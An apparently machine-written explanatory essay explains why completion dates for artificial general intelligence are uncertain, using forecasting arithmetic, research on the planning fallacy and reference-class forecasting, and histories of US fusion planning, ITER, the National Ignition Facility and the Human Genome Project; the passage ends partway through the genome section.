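# Roadmaps and timelines for AGI: why completion dates are uncertain and how milestones help

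## What an AGI roadmap contains and why its dates are uncertain

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. For most of the history of AI it was a distant hope, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes human-level AGI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. An organisation with a goal this large usually writes a roadmap for reaching it, and people eventually ask for a completion date.

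A roadmap is a plan that names a goal, the steps towards it, the order in which the planners expect those steps, and the assumptions behind them. In an invented example, the goal is AI that can do the job of a research engineer, and the planners assume that spending on chips keeps growing. They expect first a system that can work unattended for a week, and later one that can choose its own experiments. A milestone is an intermediate result defined so that others can check whether anyone has reached it. Neither step meets that definition yet, and the first would become a milestone only when someone specifies the tasks, the pass mark and who does the marking.

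A timeline puts dates on the steps. A conditional timeline gives a date or range of dates that holds only under stated conditions, such as a certain level of funding. Nearly every timeline depends on conditions, whether or not its makers state them.

Researchers who study how to make decisions with poor forecasts call a problem deeply uncertain when people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of it or the probabilities in it. The throw of a die is uncertain but not deeply so, because everybody agrees on the odds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, treats AGI forecasts as a case of deep uncertainty. It reports that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different dates.

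### Forecasts, targets and commitments

A date on a roadmap can be a forecast (what will happen), a target (what a team aims for) or a commitment (what it promises to someone else). Each can fail in a different way. A forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen; the percentages can only be judged over many such forecasts. A team that hits every target probably set them too low. A broken commitment costs somebody money. In 1871 British Columbia joined Canada on condition that a railway would reach the west coast by 1881, but the builders didn't drive the last spike until 1885, as Buehler, Griffin and Ross recount in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994).

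The categories also overlap. Moore's law began as an observation about how fast chips were improving. The semiconductor industry then wrote it into its roadmaps, and firms invested to keep up. Gordon Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", as quoted by Sarma and colleagues. An AGI date can work the same way, since an early date attracts money and talent, which may bring AGI forward. But an early date can also provoke regulation that delays AGI. So when the head of a laboratory names a year for AGI, it matters whether they are making a forecast, setting the staff a goal or reassuring investors. Sarma and colleagues add that the firms spending the most are often the ones with the earliest dates, so the spending and the dates are not independent evidence for each other.

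### Why an AGI date is hard to give

Completion dates for AGI are uncertain partly because researchers disagree about which steps remain. Many expect today's methods to be enough, given more computing power, more data and steady small improvements. If they are right, a roadmap is mostly a list of things to buy and build. Others think something is missing, perhaps an internal model of how the world works or a grasp of cause and effect. The roadmap would then include a step that nobody can yet describe, so nobody could estimate how long it would take.

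Sarma and colleagues regard this as arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. They cite steady improvement in performance with computing power, over several orders of magnitude, as evidence for the optimists, and failures on unfamiliar tasks and long chains of reasoning as evidence for the sceptics. They also describe a stronger doubt, that current systems may be unable to invent the methods that would replace them. Recent results weigh somewhat against that doubt. Genewein and colleagues' examples of what AI has lately done include translating a codebase of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks and writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. But those tasks have a clear test of success, and finding a new basis for AI may not have one.

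People also disagree about what counts as reaching AGI. Some definitions concern paid work, others human cognition or the power to improve AI itself, and even people who share a definition date different events. A system may exist inside a laboratory years before it is in wide use, and be in wide use years before it changes the economy. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date (the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened) was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour.

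Uneven ability also makes completion dates harder to predict. A system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that promises about AGI concern a future so vague that nobody can test them now, and that this vagueness helps to keep investment coming. The criticism is fair when a promise has neither a date nor a test, but it applies much less to a roadmap with milestones that outsiders can check next year.

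Completion dates also depend on how fast the inputs to AI grow. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth rates. Computing power per dollar rises about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware rises about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold. The product is roughly tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". If, for illustration, AGI needs 100,000 times today's effective compute, tenfold growth would take five years to reach it. If spending stops growing and the other rates hold, growth drops to 4.5-fold a year and the wait becomes about 7.7 years. If algorithms instead improve sixfold a year, an estimate that Genewein and colleagues also cite, the wait shrinks to about 3.7 years. The actual compute requirement is unknown, which adds further uncertainty. Policy can also move the date. Sarma and colleagues list regulation, public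 backlash, tighter credit and shortages of computing power among the possible causes of a new "AI winter", a long slump in research.

AI can also speed up its own development. Suppose a project has ten years of work left at today's pace, and AI tools make each year 25% more productive than the year before. The first six years then bring 1, 1.25, 1.56, 1.95, 2.44 and 3.05 years' worth of progress, or 11.3 in total. The project finishes during the sixth year, more than four years earlier than a planner who ignored the speed-up would have predicted. A planner who counted on the speed-up can miss by as much in the other direction if the gains stop because chips are scarce or experiments can't be run any faster.

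The speed-up is hard to measure. Sarma and colleagues cite a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them, but believed they were 20% faster. The tools are far better now, but much of the evidence on how AI speeds up AI research still consists of self-reports by laboratory staff.

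If each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner, small errors in the assumed rate grow into large errors in the date. Such growth would mathematically reach infinity in a finite time, but in practice limits eventually slow it, producing an S-curve, and nobody knows where those limits lie. Genewein and colleagues conclude that a mean or median date may be of little use for decisions. For example, a forecaster might believe that AGI will come either within four years or not for another twenty. The median could then fall between those periods, in years the forecaster thinks unlikely.

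### The arithmetic of steps and conditions

Suppose that a project has five necessary steps, that each has an 80% chance of finishing on time, and that the steps are independent, so that a delay in one has no bearing on the others. The chance that all five are on time is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33,

or about 33%. Each step looks safe and the plan as a whole will probably slip. For the whole plan to have an 80% chance, each step would need about 96%.

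Real steps are seldom independent, because they share a budget, a supply of chips or a few key people. Positive correlation makes it more likely that all the steps finish on time, and also that they all finish late. If five steps, each with an 80% chance of being on time, were always on time or late together, the chance that all five were on time would be 80%, rather than the 33% for independent steps. In a milder case, there is an even chance that funding holds. Each step has a 95% chance of being on time if it does and a 65% chance if it doesn't. Every step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all five are on time rises to about 44%, and the chance that all five are late rises to about eight times its value for independent steps. Correlation can also be negative. If two teams compete for the same engineers, one team's finishing on time can make the other late, and the chance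 that all five steps are on time can fall below 33%.

The weakness of this calculation is that it assumes every step is necessary. Someone who breaks AGI into many steps and multiplies their probabilities can make it look as improbable as they like. If there are two independent routes, each with a 33% chance of being on time, the chance that at least one is on time is about 55%. Several laboratories are working on AGI, and there is more than one idea of how to reach it, so a step that looks necessary on one team's roadmap may turn out to be avoidable.

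Conditions call for a different sum. To find the chance that a project is done by some date T, list conditions that cover every case without overlapping, and add up:

P(done by T) = Σ P(condition) × P(done by T, given the condition).

Suppose a project has a 60% chance of keeping its funding. Its chance of finishing by date T is 50% if funding continues and 10% if it stops. The overall chance of finishing by T is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34, or 34%. A team that announces "50% by T" without saying that this assumes continued funding has overstated its chances by nearly half.

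Writing the parts out also shows where two forecasters disagree. A second forecaster who accepts the 50% and the 10%, but gives continued funding only a 30% chance, arrives at 22%. The two disagree about funding, so arguing about the technology won't settle it. Under deep uncertainty, people may not agree on any probability for continued funding. The conditional figures are still useful then, because the answer lies between 10% and 50%, and anyone can adjust their estimate within that range as they learn more about funding. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for a related reason. An official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance can't tell whether a particular decision would change it.

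Investors tend to put money into technology that is already working, so research is more likely to be going well in the futures where it is well funded. A forecast of "If funded, 50%" therefore does not mean that providing the funding would make the probability 50%.

### How ordinary projects run late

The percentages above are invented, but people who give real ones tend to be too optimistic. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave the name "planning fallacy" to the tendency to expect one's own project to finish sooner than similar projects did. Buehler and colleagues tested it on 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing an honours thesis. On average, the students predicted that they would submit in 33.9 days, but they took 55.5. When asked to assume that everything went as badly as it possibly could, they predicted an average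 of 48.6 days. Only 29.7% finished by the date they had thought most likely, and fewer than half finished by their worst-case date. The averages understate the delay because they leave out four students who had still not finished when the researchers stopped counting two semesters later.

A thesis is a large and unfamiliar job, so the same team asked other students to predict how long it would take them to finish tasks they meant to do in the coming week. The students predicted 5.8 days for academic tasks, which took 10.7, and 5.0 days for tasks such as fixing a bicycle or cleaning a flat, which took 9.2. They had been about 70 to 74% sure of their dates, but met roughly 40% of them. When another group thought aloud while predicting, 71% of their thoughts were plans for the work, 3% were about what might go wrong, and they rarely mentioned past projects.

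Another of the experiments, with 123 students and a one-hour computer exercise, has the most bearing on roadmaps. Students who simply predicted when they would finish said 5.5 days and took 6.8. Reminding students how late they usually finished made little difference. Some students also had to describe how they could end up finishing the exercise at their usual time. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, so the group showed no optimistic bias. Their individual predictions were still off by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 for students without this help, but the errors were now as likely to be early as late. Using past completion times honestly can therefore keep a schedule from being too optimistic without making it precise.

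These were students with small jobs, but later researchers have found the same bias in many kinds of personal, academic and work tasks, according to *Backward planning*, a more recent study of time predictions. For large projects, the main evidence comes from Bent Flyvbjerg of Oxford University, who has compiled a database of more than 16,000. By his count, only 8.5% meet their initial estimates of both cost and time, and 0.5% also deliver the promised benefits (The Economist, *Why do big projects go wrong*, 2023). In a smaller set that Flyvbjerg (2021) presents in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, the average road cost 1.24 times its estimate, the average railway 1.40 and the average dam 1.96.

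Average overruns hide how far the worst projects exceed their estimates. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, compared estimated and actual costs for 4,677 information technology projects. The median project came in on budget, but the mean cost was 1.8 times the estimate because a minority went far over. In the most extreme case, a small job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000, about 280 times as much. Overruns followed a power law, a distribution in which extreme values become rarer only slowly. For the 962 projects with schedule data, the fitted curve implies that, among those more than 8% over schedule, about a quarter took at least twice as long as planned and about a tenth at least three times as long. A planner who assumes a bell curve will expect such delays to be much rarer. Overruns are probably worse than these figures suggest,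 since the sample leaves out cancelled projects and only 29 of the 367 firms that the researchers approached agreed to share data.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues think that the long tail comes from links between parts. In their computer simulation, 300 components each cost one unit, a randomly chosen component runs over, and the overrun spreads to whatever is connected to it. In most runs the total overrun is small, but when it starts in or reaches one of the few heavily connected components, the total cost rises sharply. They assume that an overrun passes undiminished from part to part, so the simulation shows only that links could produce such a tail. The result is consistent with the arithmetic of correlated steps, where a shared cause can delay every step at once.

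Flyvbjerg argues that planners of very large projects, as well as being optimistic, often understate costs on purpose to win approval. He quotes an engineer who explained that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". Correcting for optimism won't prevent deliberate understatement, and AGI developers face a similar temptation because they need enormous sums from investors.

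### Why AGI has no obvious reference class

The standard remedy for the planning fallacy is reference class forecasting, which estimates a new project from the results of a set of comparable past projects, called a reference class. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes the method as choosing the class, working out how its members' results were distributed, and then comparing the new project with that distribution. At least at first, the planner ignores everything that makes the new project special.

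The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) reports that the class for roads held 172 completed projects, of which 40% had overrun their budgets by at most 10% and 80% by at most 32%. A ministry that will accept a one-in-five risk of going over budget on a £100 million road should therefore set aside £132 million, or more if it wants less risk. Nobody has to foresee what will go wrong, because the figures already include the effects of whatever went wrong on the earlier roads.

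The first difficulty for AGI is choosing a reference class. It could be large construction projects, software projects, scientific programmes aimed at something nobody had done before, or past predictions about AI. These would lead to very different estimates, and there are no completed AGI projects to help choose between them. Sarma and colleagues consider historical analogies of limited value here for this reason. They also note that AGI forecasters have no track record on the question, because AGI does not yet exist.

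Flyvbjerg would be suspicious of this. He calls the habit of seeing one's own project as a special case "uniqueness bias", and reports that managers who think their project is unique perform worse than others. His best example of resisting this bias is the Apollo programme. NASA's leaders rejected the claim that a Moon landing was like nothing before it, arguing that the basic knowledge and technology already existed. They also raised their engineers' estimate from $13 billion to $20 billion to allow for the unknown, and Apollo came in on budget.

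The objection is a good one, but it depends on NASA's reason for refusing. Researchers disagree about whether the basic knowledge for AGI already exists. If scaling up current methods is enough, AGI resembles Apollo and large engineering projects are a sensible comparison, but they are the wrong one if a discovery is missing. Choosing a reference class therefore cannot settle the argument over the steps, because the choice already assumes an answer. Flyvbjerg grants that a truly unique project would have no outside record to draw on, though he thinks such projects are rare.

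Another reason not to add the usual allowance for delay to an AGI date is that the planning fallacy concerns people predicting their own work. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict how long someone else would take, the observers overestimated. Many AGI forecasters are observers in this sense, and their dates have lately been moving earlier. In surveys of AI researchers, the median date for human-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Automatically allowing for delay might suit a laboratory's own schedule but make an outsider's forecast worse.

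Some parts of an AGI roadmap have a reference class, even though the whole does not. If a plan includes new power stations, planners can compare them with the 100 power plants in Flyvbjerg's data, which cost 1.36 times their estimates on average. They can also compare data centers with other buildings, and date both kinds of construction from the record of similar projects. The research steps need much wider date ranges, with the conditions stated beside them.

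## Fusion power: a different date for each level of funding

American fusion planners faced much the same problem in 1976 as AGI planners do now. They gave several dates for a working reactor, each tied to a level of funding. Nuclear fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. The easiest fuel to use is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, but even that has to reach about 100 million degrees. At that temperature it is a plasma, an electrically charged gas that cools quickly if it touches a wall. The leading design for holding the plasma is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields. Tokamaks already worked as experiments in 1976, but none had come close to producing as much energy as it took to heat the plasma, and physicists were still pursuing several rival designs.

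### The plan of July 1976

The US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) ran the programme, and its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) aimed at a demonstration reactor, a working power station that would help electricity companies judge whether to buy others. The planners divided the factors that would affect the pace into policy variables and technical variables. The policy variables were the country's need for fusion power, its intent (what it expected by when, and how high a priority it gave the work) and funding. The technical variables were the results that physicists and engineers would get. The policy variables were "finally decided by others", so the planners wrote five plans, called Logics, for ERDA's leadership, the White House budget office and Congress to choose from.

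| Logic | How the work would proceed | Demonstration reactor | Total cost in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Level-of-effort research | Research at an arbitrary level, to build understanding | Perhaps never | None given |
| II. Moderately expanding | New projects wait until there is money | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | Projects start once the science justifies them | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
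| IV. Accelerated | Teams work on many problems at once, and money is a secondary limit | About 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | The government grants every reasonable request at once | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The totals run from fiscal year 1978 to the reactor's first operation, and ERDA summarised them as roughly $15 billion. Up to Logic IV, faster programmes cost less because they pay for staff and laboratories over fewer years. These operating costs come to $10.1 billion over the 28 years of Logic II and $8.3 billion over the 16 years of Logic IV. Logic V loses that advantage because teams would build several machines at once instead of waiting to see which design works best, which nearly doubles the cost of construction.

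Congress votes on one year's funding at a time, though, and the yearly sums were daunting. Logic III, which ERDA worked out in most detail, started from $159 million in 1976, rose to $755 million by 1982 and peaked at just over $1 billion in 1995. ERDA said the country could also aim for an earlier date at the same cost by taking more risk, which meant starting each machine with less evidence from the one before. It did not think anyone could calculate how the overall risk differed between Logics.

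Even with Logic III's level of funding, the date depended on results. In 1979 the planners would rate tokamak physics and tokamak engineering separately as good, fair or poor, and use the ratings to decide what to build next. In the reference case, a test reactor would start in 1985, an experimental power reactor in 1991 and the demonstration reactor in 1998. In an optimistic variant, good results would let the planners go straight to an experimental power reactor, and the demonstration reactor would run in 1995. In a pessimistic variant, the programme would first need another large experiment with ordinary hydrogen, delaying the demonstration reactor to 2005. For a poor rating, the plan gave no date, only a reassessment in 1982. If tokamaks proved disappointing, a rival design called the magnetic mirror might lead to a demonstration reactor around 2004, and the remaining designs to one around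 2007.

ERDA estimated that mediocre rather than good technical results would delay a reactor by about ten years, and that modest rather than generous funding would delay it by about fifteen. With too little money, it estimated, a reactor might never be built.

### Planning backwards from the reactor

Most of this is what ERDA called "roll-forward" planning, in which a team looks at its current machines and works out what should come next. The plan also used "roll-back" planning, in which the team describes the finished reactor in detail, lists the tests that would have to succeed before anyone could build it, and sets up work to carry out those tests.

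ERDA's list had 21 elements. Four were physics questions, such as how to keep impurities out of the plasma. The other 17 were mostly engineering, and included superconducting magnets, tritium handling, plant maintenance and economics. Each element had to pass through four levels of test: an early test, a test giving high confidence, a definitive test and a full-scale prototype. ERDA justified each big machine partly by the tests it would provide. A chart for the reference case showed roughly when each element should reach each level, so a manager could check in, say, 1986 whether the magnets or the wall materials were behind schedule.

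A team that planned only forwards might improve its plasmas for twenty years and then discover that nobody had worked out how to repair a radioactive reactor. To plan backwards, however, planners must be able to describe the finished product. ERDA could say in some detail what a fusion power station would contain, but AGI planners may not be able to do the same. Researchers who disagree about whether AGI needs a new idea would draw up different lists, although they could still agree on many of the tests.

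### From the 1980 Act to a plan without a date

Stephen Dean, who chaired the group that prepared the plan, later ran Fusion Power Associates, which promotes fusion research, so his account is an insider's. In *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004), he calls the 1970s the programme's "Golden Age". Congress then wrote the plan into law in the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980, which called for a "$20 billion, 20-year" effort leading to a demonstration plant around the end of the century. President Carter signed it on 7 October. Three months later Ronald Reagan took office and declared the energy crisis over. According to Dean, the government never implemented the Act's provisions. In ERDA's terms, the need had fallen, and intent and funding fell with it. The United States completed the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), begun in the 1970s, but built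 none of the larger machines that were supposed to follow it.

The *Final Report* (1990) of the Fusion Policy Advisory Committee, which advised the Secretary of Energy, proposed a demonstration plant by 2025 and a commercial one by 2040. The demonstration plant was then 35 years away, whereas the reference date in 1976 had been 22 years away. The new date also depended on total fusion spending, including research for the nuclear weapons programme, reaching about $1 billion a year over the next seven years. The panel warned that without the first instalments for new machines, fusion would remain "only a research effort without reasonably-timed energy objectives".

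That warning proved accurate. The panel had assumed that the budget for magnetic fusion would rise from $318 million in 1990 to $620 million in 1996. Congress instead cut it from $365 million in 1995 to $244 million in 1996, and told the Department of Energy to stop working to a schedule and concentrate on the underlying science. In January 1996 an advisory committee described a "restructured" programme with no target date for a demonstration plant. TFTR closed in 1997. Fusion scientists drew up a new roadmap without a timetable in the late 1990s.

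Dean's graph shows planned and actual funding moving far apart. For 1990, Logic III called for $746 million and the slower Logic II for $613 million, both in 1978 dollars. Actual funding that year was $318 million, or about $160 million in 1978 dollars after adjusting for consumer prices. For 1996, the two plans called for $852 million and $571 million, and the country spent about $100 million, again in 1978 dollars. Actual funding was about a fifth of the Logic III level in 1990 and about an eighth in 1996.

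### Whether anything refuted the forecast

No demonstration reactor ran in 1998, but the plan's defenders are logically right to reply that the date was for a programme that never took place. Similarly, if a doctor says that a patient will recover after taking certain pills, and the patient never takes them, the patient's continued illness is no evidence that the doctor was wrong.

Nor is this evidence that ERDA's forecast was right. Someone who believed in 1976 that Logic III's money would produce a reactor in 1998, and someone who believed it would take until 2040, could both still hold their opinions today. ERDA also gave a date for each level of funding but no probability that the funding would come, and readers need both to make an overall forecast. People who remembered 1998 as "the date for fusion" were assuming a probability close to 100%.

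The history that followed looked most like Logic I, a pace at which ERDA forecast that a practical system "might never be built". That forecast fits what happened, but it would have fitted almost any outcome. The plan made precise forecasts only for futures that did not come about. The Logic I forecast would have been easier to judge if ERDA had said what that program should achieve by 1990, for example how hot and dense a plasma the existing machines would produce.

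A few parts of the plan can be checked anyway, and the results are mixed. Dean reports that TFTR and two similar machines, in Britain and Japan, reached conditions close to breakeven, where fusion releases about as much energy as it takes to heat the plasma. This favours the plan, since it means tokamak physics was not a dead end. But TFTR was due to be operating by mid-1981 and did not produce its first plasma until December 1982, about a year and a half late, even though this was the milestone least affected by the later cuts.

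ERDA's cost estimates look worse. It allowed $2.63 billion in 1978 dollars, or very roughly $13 billion today, for building four successive tokamaks, the last of them the demonstration reactor. ITER, a single experimental tokamak now under construction in the south of France, will generate no electricity, and the European Union is paying almost half the cost of building it. *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global* (Feore, 2026) reports that European auditors put the EU's contribution alone at €25.8 billion, €4.2 billion more than before. These sums are not strictly comparable, and sharing the manufacture among seven partners makes ITER more expensive. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that the funding in Logic III would not have covered the machines it planned. If so, the date would probably have slipped even if Congress had paid in full.

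AGI's funding situation is closer to the opposite of fusion's. Spending on AI hardware has been growing fast lately, so forecasts that assumed continued investment are getting it. If the predicted dates pass without AGI, the forecasters won't be able to blame a lack of money.

### ITER: money and delay

ITER is the closest thing to a test of what happens when governments do pay for fusion. Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1985 to develop fusion together. China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are now building a machine designed to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, in pulses of 400 seconds. The project had early trouble over money and politics. The United States left in 1998 over the €10 billion price and returned in 2003, and the partners spent 18 months deadlocked over where to build.

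Delays continued after the ITER partners committed themselves in the 2006 treaty that set up the ITER Organization. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that in 2011 the planned date for first plasma moved from 2016 to 2019, and a year later to 2020. In 2016 the ITER Council, which governs the project, moved it to December 2025 and called the new schedule "challenging but technically achievable", as Nuclear Engineering International reported. In November 2017 the Council reviewed the project's indicators and concluded that it was still on track for success, according to *ITER Update* (2017). Within three years the ITER Organization was saying publicly that it could not meet the 2025 date. In 2024 it proposed starting research in 2034 and operation with deuterium and tritium in 2039.

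ITER Organization's *Summary of Presentation by Pietro Barabaschi, ITER Director-General* (2024) attributes ITER's delays to the pandemic, parts that were harder to make than expected, faults that needed repair, and over-optimistic plans for manufacturing and assembly. Physics World adds cracked cooling pipes and a brief halt in 2022 over the French nuclear regulator's concerns about radiation shielding. Neither source lists a shortage of money. ITER is nearly ten times as large and heavy as any earlier tokamak, and many of its problems are common in very large projects, with the added difficulty that nobody had made most of the parts before.

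The 2016 and 2034 dates for ITER are for different events, so the 18 years between them don't measure the project's delay. A baseline is the official schedule and budget against which people measure a project. Under ITER's 2016 baseline, the first plasma was a brief test with hydrogen in an unfinished machine, at a current of 100,000 amperes. Engineers would then have spent years installing the remaining parts and raising the current 150-fold. The 2024 baseline drops that test and starts with a more complete machine.

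| Step | 2016 baseline | 2024 baseline | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plasma, a brief low-energy test | 2025 | Dropped | No comparison |
| Start of research operation | No equivalent | 2034 | No comparison |
| Fusion with deuterium alone | About 2035 | 2035 | Little or none |
| Full plasma current or magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 | 3 years |
| Operation with deuterium and tritium | 2035 | 2039 | 4 years |

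The steps that appear in both plans are delayed by at most four years, less than half the nine years between 2025 and 2034. Barabaschi has called the old first plasma "rather symbolic", and there was a good case for dropping it once the project was late and more of the parts were available. But outsiders had used that milestone to follow ITER for years, so dropping it made the total delay hard to state. The four-year figure counts only delays since 2016, and by then the first plasma had already moved from 2016 to 2025. A project that redefines its first milestone whenever it falls behind could always report a modest delay. ITER's managers avoided the worst of this by publishing the dates of later steps under both plans, so anyone can compare them.

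The dates have not changed since then. In November 2024 the Council endorsed the overall approach but asked for phases and gates, which are points where a project must show a stated result before continuing. The ITER Organization's *36th ITER Council Meeting* (2025) confirmed that work would continue under the first phase, which lasts until the end of 2028. The project is working towards 2034 and 2039 in phases, and the Council can review the plan before the later phases.

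The ITER Organization's *37th ITER Council Meeting* (2025) reported that the project was slightly ahead of its new schedule and below planned cost for 2024 and 2025. In late November 2026, engineers installed the seventh of nine sections of the reactor's core, lowering the 1,400-tonne piece with five centimetres of clearance on each side. Assembly was then six months ahead of the 2024 baseline, and the last two sections were due in the second quarter of 2027, according to a Chinese news site, 观察者网's *全球最大“人造太阳”建造有了新进展* (2026).

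This is better evidence than the Council's optimism of 2017, because anyone can count the sections. But it is still early, and the project is ahead of a schedule that its managers drew up knowing about the previous delays. The hardest part of the plan, commissioning a complete machine and running it with tritium, comes years after the current phase. European officials seem to have become wary of giving dates for what follows. As Feore reports, the EU's fusion strategy of December 2026 aims to have laws, industry and finance ready by 2034 for companies to build the first commercial plants, but that is not a target for generating electricity.

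### The National Ignition Facility

Physics can also cause delay, as it did at the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California. NIF uses lasers rather than magnetic fields. The lasers make a pellet of fuel, at most a few millimetres across, collapse so fast that it can burn before it flies apart. The goal is ignition, in which the fusion reactions heat the fuel enough to keep themselves going. The Department of Energy's defence programmes fund this research because it is useful for nuclear weapons work, so it escaped most of the cuts that hit magnetic fusion.

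In 1990 the Fusion Policy Advisory Committee thought that scientists could probably ignite a pellet by about 2000 if the government upgraded an existing laser to about one megajoule. The government chose to build NIF, and by 2004 Dean was giving a date of around 2010 for ignition. The builders finished the laser in 2009, with much more energy than the committee had asked for. Computer simulations had suggested that the pellets would ignite, but real pellets collapsed less evenly than simulated ones, mixed with the material around them, and did not ignite. Researchers spent the next decade changing the pellets, their containers and the timing of the laser pulses.

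On 5 December 2022, a pellet released about 3.15 megajoules of energy after the lasers had delivered 2.05. The date of first ignition depends on the definition, because a shot in August 2021 had already met a widely used physical criterion, although the pellet released only about 70% of the energy that the lasers put in. Neither shot came close to what a power station would need, since the lasers draw roughly a hundred times as much energy from the grid as they deliver to the target.

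By the stricter definition, ignition came about 12 years later than Dean had expected in 2004 and 22 years later than the committee had hoped in 1990. Building NIF accounted for part of the 22-year delay, but after 2009 the scientists had the machine and the money and still did not understand how the pellets behaved. This one research step, at a well-funded laboratory, missed its date by more than the ten years that separated ERDA's optimistic and pessimistic variants for the whole path to a reactor.

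## The Human Genome Project: short-term goals revised along the way

The planners of the Human Genome Project also promised something that the technology of the day could not deliver, but they finished early and within budget, which few large projects do. The human genome, the full set of human DNA, is a chain of about 3 billion chemical units called bases, which come in four kinds. Sequencing means reading the order of the bases. In 1990 the US government set out to sequence the whole genome by the end of 2005 for about $3 billion in 1991 dollars. In April 2003 the project's leaders announced that they had finished for $2.7 billion, according to *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which led the American effort with the Department of Energy (DOE).

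### The promise and the technology of 1990

The $3 billion budget was 30 times the earliest estimate. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, traces that estimate to discussions in 1984 and 1985, when scientists expected to spend about $100 million over ten to twenty years. Estimates rose as more people studied the work, and in 1988 the National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* recommended $200 million a year for 15 years. The project ultimately cost less than this larger budget.

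The council's committee advised the government to pay for maps, pilot projects and better methods before sequencing the whole genome. Each project was meant to improve scale or efficiency five- to tenfold. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and DOE kept to that order in their first five-year plan, *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990).

By then scientists had sequenced slightly more than 5 million human bases, under 0.2% of the total, in many short stretches. Laboratories that routinely sequenced DNA spent $2 to $5 per finished base, so the whole genome would have cost $6 billion to $15 billion, or two to five times the project's entire budget. In the most advanced laboratories, one person with one machine could finish about 2,000 bases a day from prepared DNA. At that speed, one person working every day would have needed about 4,100 years to sequence the genome.

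NIH and DOE therefore decided that nobody would start sequencing anything as large as a whole chromosome until the cost fell below 50 cents a base, and that they would review the cost after five years. At 50 cents, the genome would cost $1.5 billion, leaving half the budget for everything else. The planners wrote that it was "by no means certain" that improving the existing technology would be enough, so they also paid for research on several untried methods.

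Most of the other five-year goals were closer to what scientists could already do. One was a genetic map of 600 to 1,500 markers, which are DNA landmarks that researchers can follow through families. Another was a physical map with a landmark about every 100,000 bases. Both maps would help researchers find the genes behind diseases, even if sequencing never became cheap.

### The revisions of 1993 and 1998

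The agencies replaced the first plan in 1993, two years before it was due to end. DOE's *Research Goals* attributes this to "unexpected progress". *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project*, by Collins and Galas, the heads of the two agencies' genome programmes, describes more mixed progress. The genetic map was on course for 1995, and they thought sequencing might cost 50 cents a base by 1996. But the physical map was on course to have a landmark only every 300,000 bases, so they moved the deadline for the finer version from 1995 to 1998. They dropped a goal of supporting 600 trainees a year because there were too few places to train them. The project was also short of money, with $170.6 million in 1993 against a planned $218.9 million.

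Sequencing was the worst problem. According to BioWorld, Francis Collins, who ran the NIH programme, said it had to become 100 times faster to meet the 2005 deadline. The first plan set a goal for the cost of sequencing each base but not for how many bases laboratories should finish each year. Collins and Galas added a goal of 50 million bases a year by 1998, with 80 million finished in total across all species. At 50 million a year, the human genome alone would still have taken 60 years, so the milestone made sense only if output kept growing exponentially afterwards.

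By September 1998, public databases held 180 million human bases and about 110 million from other species, more than three times the goal, according to NHGRI's *Genome Project Leaders Announce Intent to Finish Sequencing the Human Genome* (1998). But 180 million was only 6% of the human genome, and more than half of the project's 15 years had passed. At that average rate, the work would have taken over a century. The project's leaders nevertheless moved the completion date two years earlier, to the end of 2003. By the end of 2001, they planned to finish a third of the genome and produce a "working draft" that, together with the finished parts, would cover at least 90%.

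For this they needed to finish 500 million bases a year at 25 cents or less each. In 1998, laboratories could finish about 90 million a year at about 50 cents each. The managers had already let large-scale human sequencing begin with the cost at about the threshold set in the 1990 plan, although the plan had called for the cost to be well below it.

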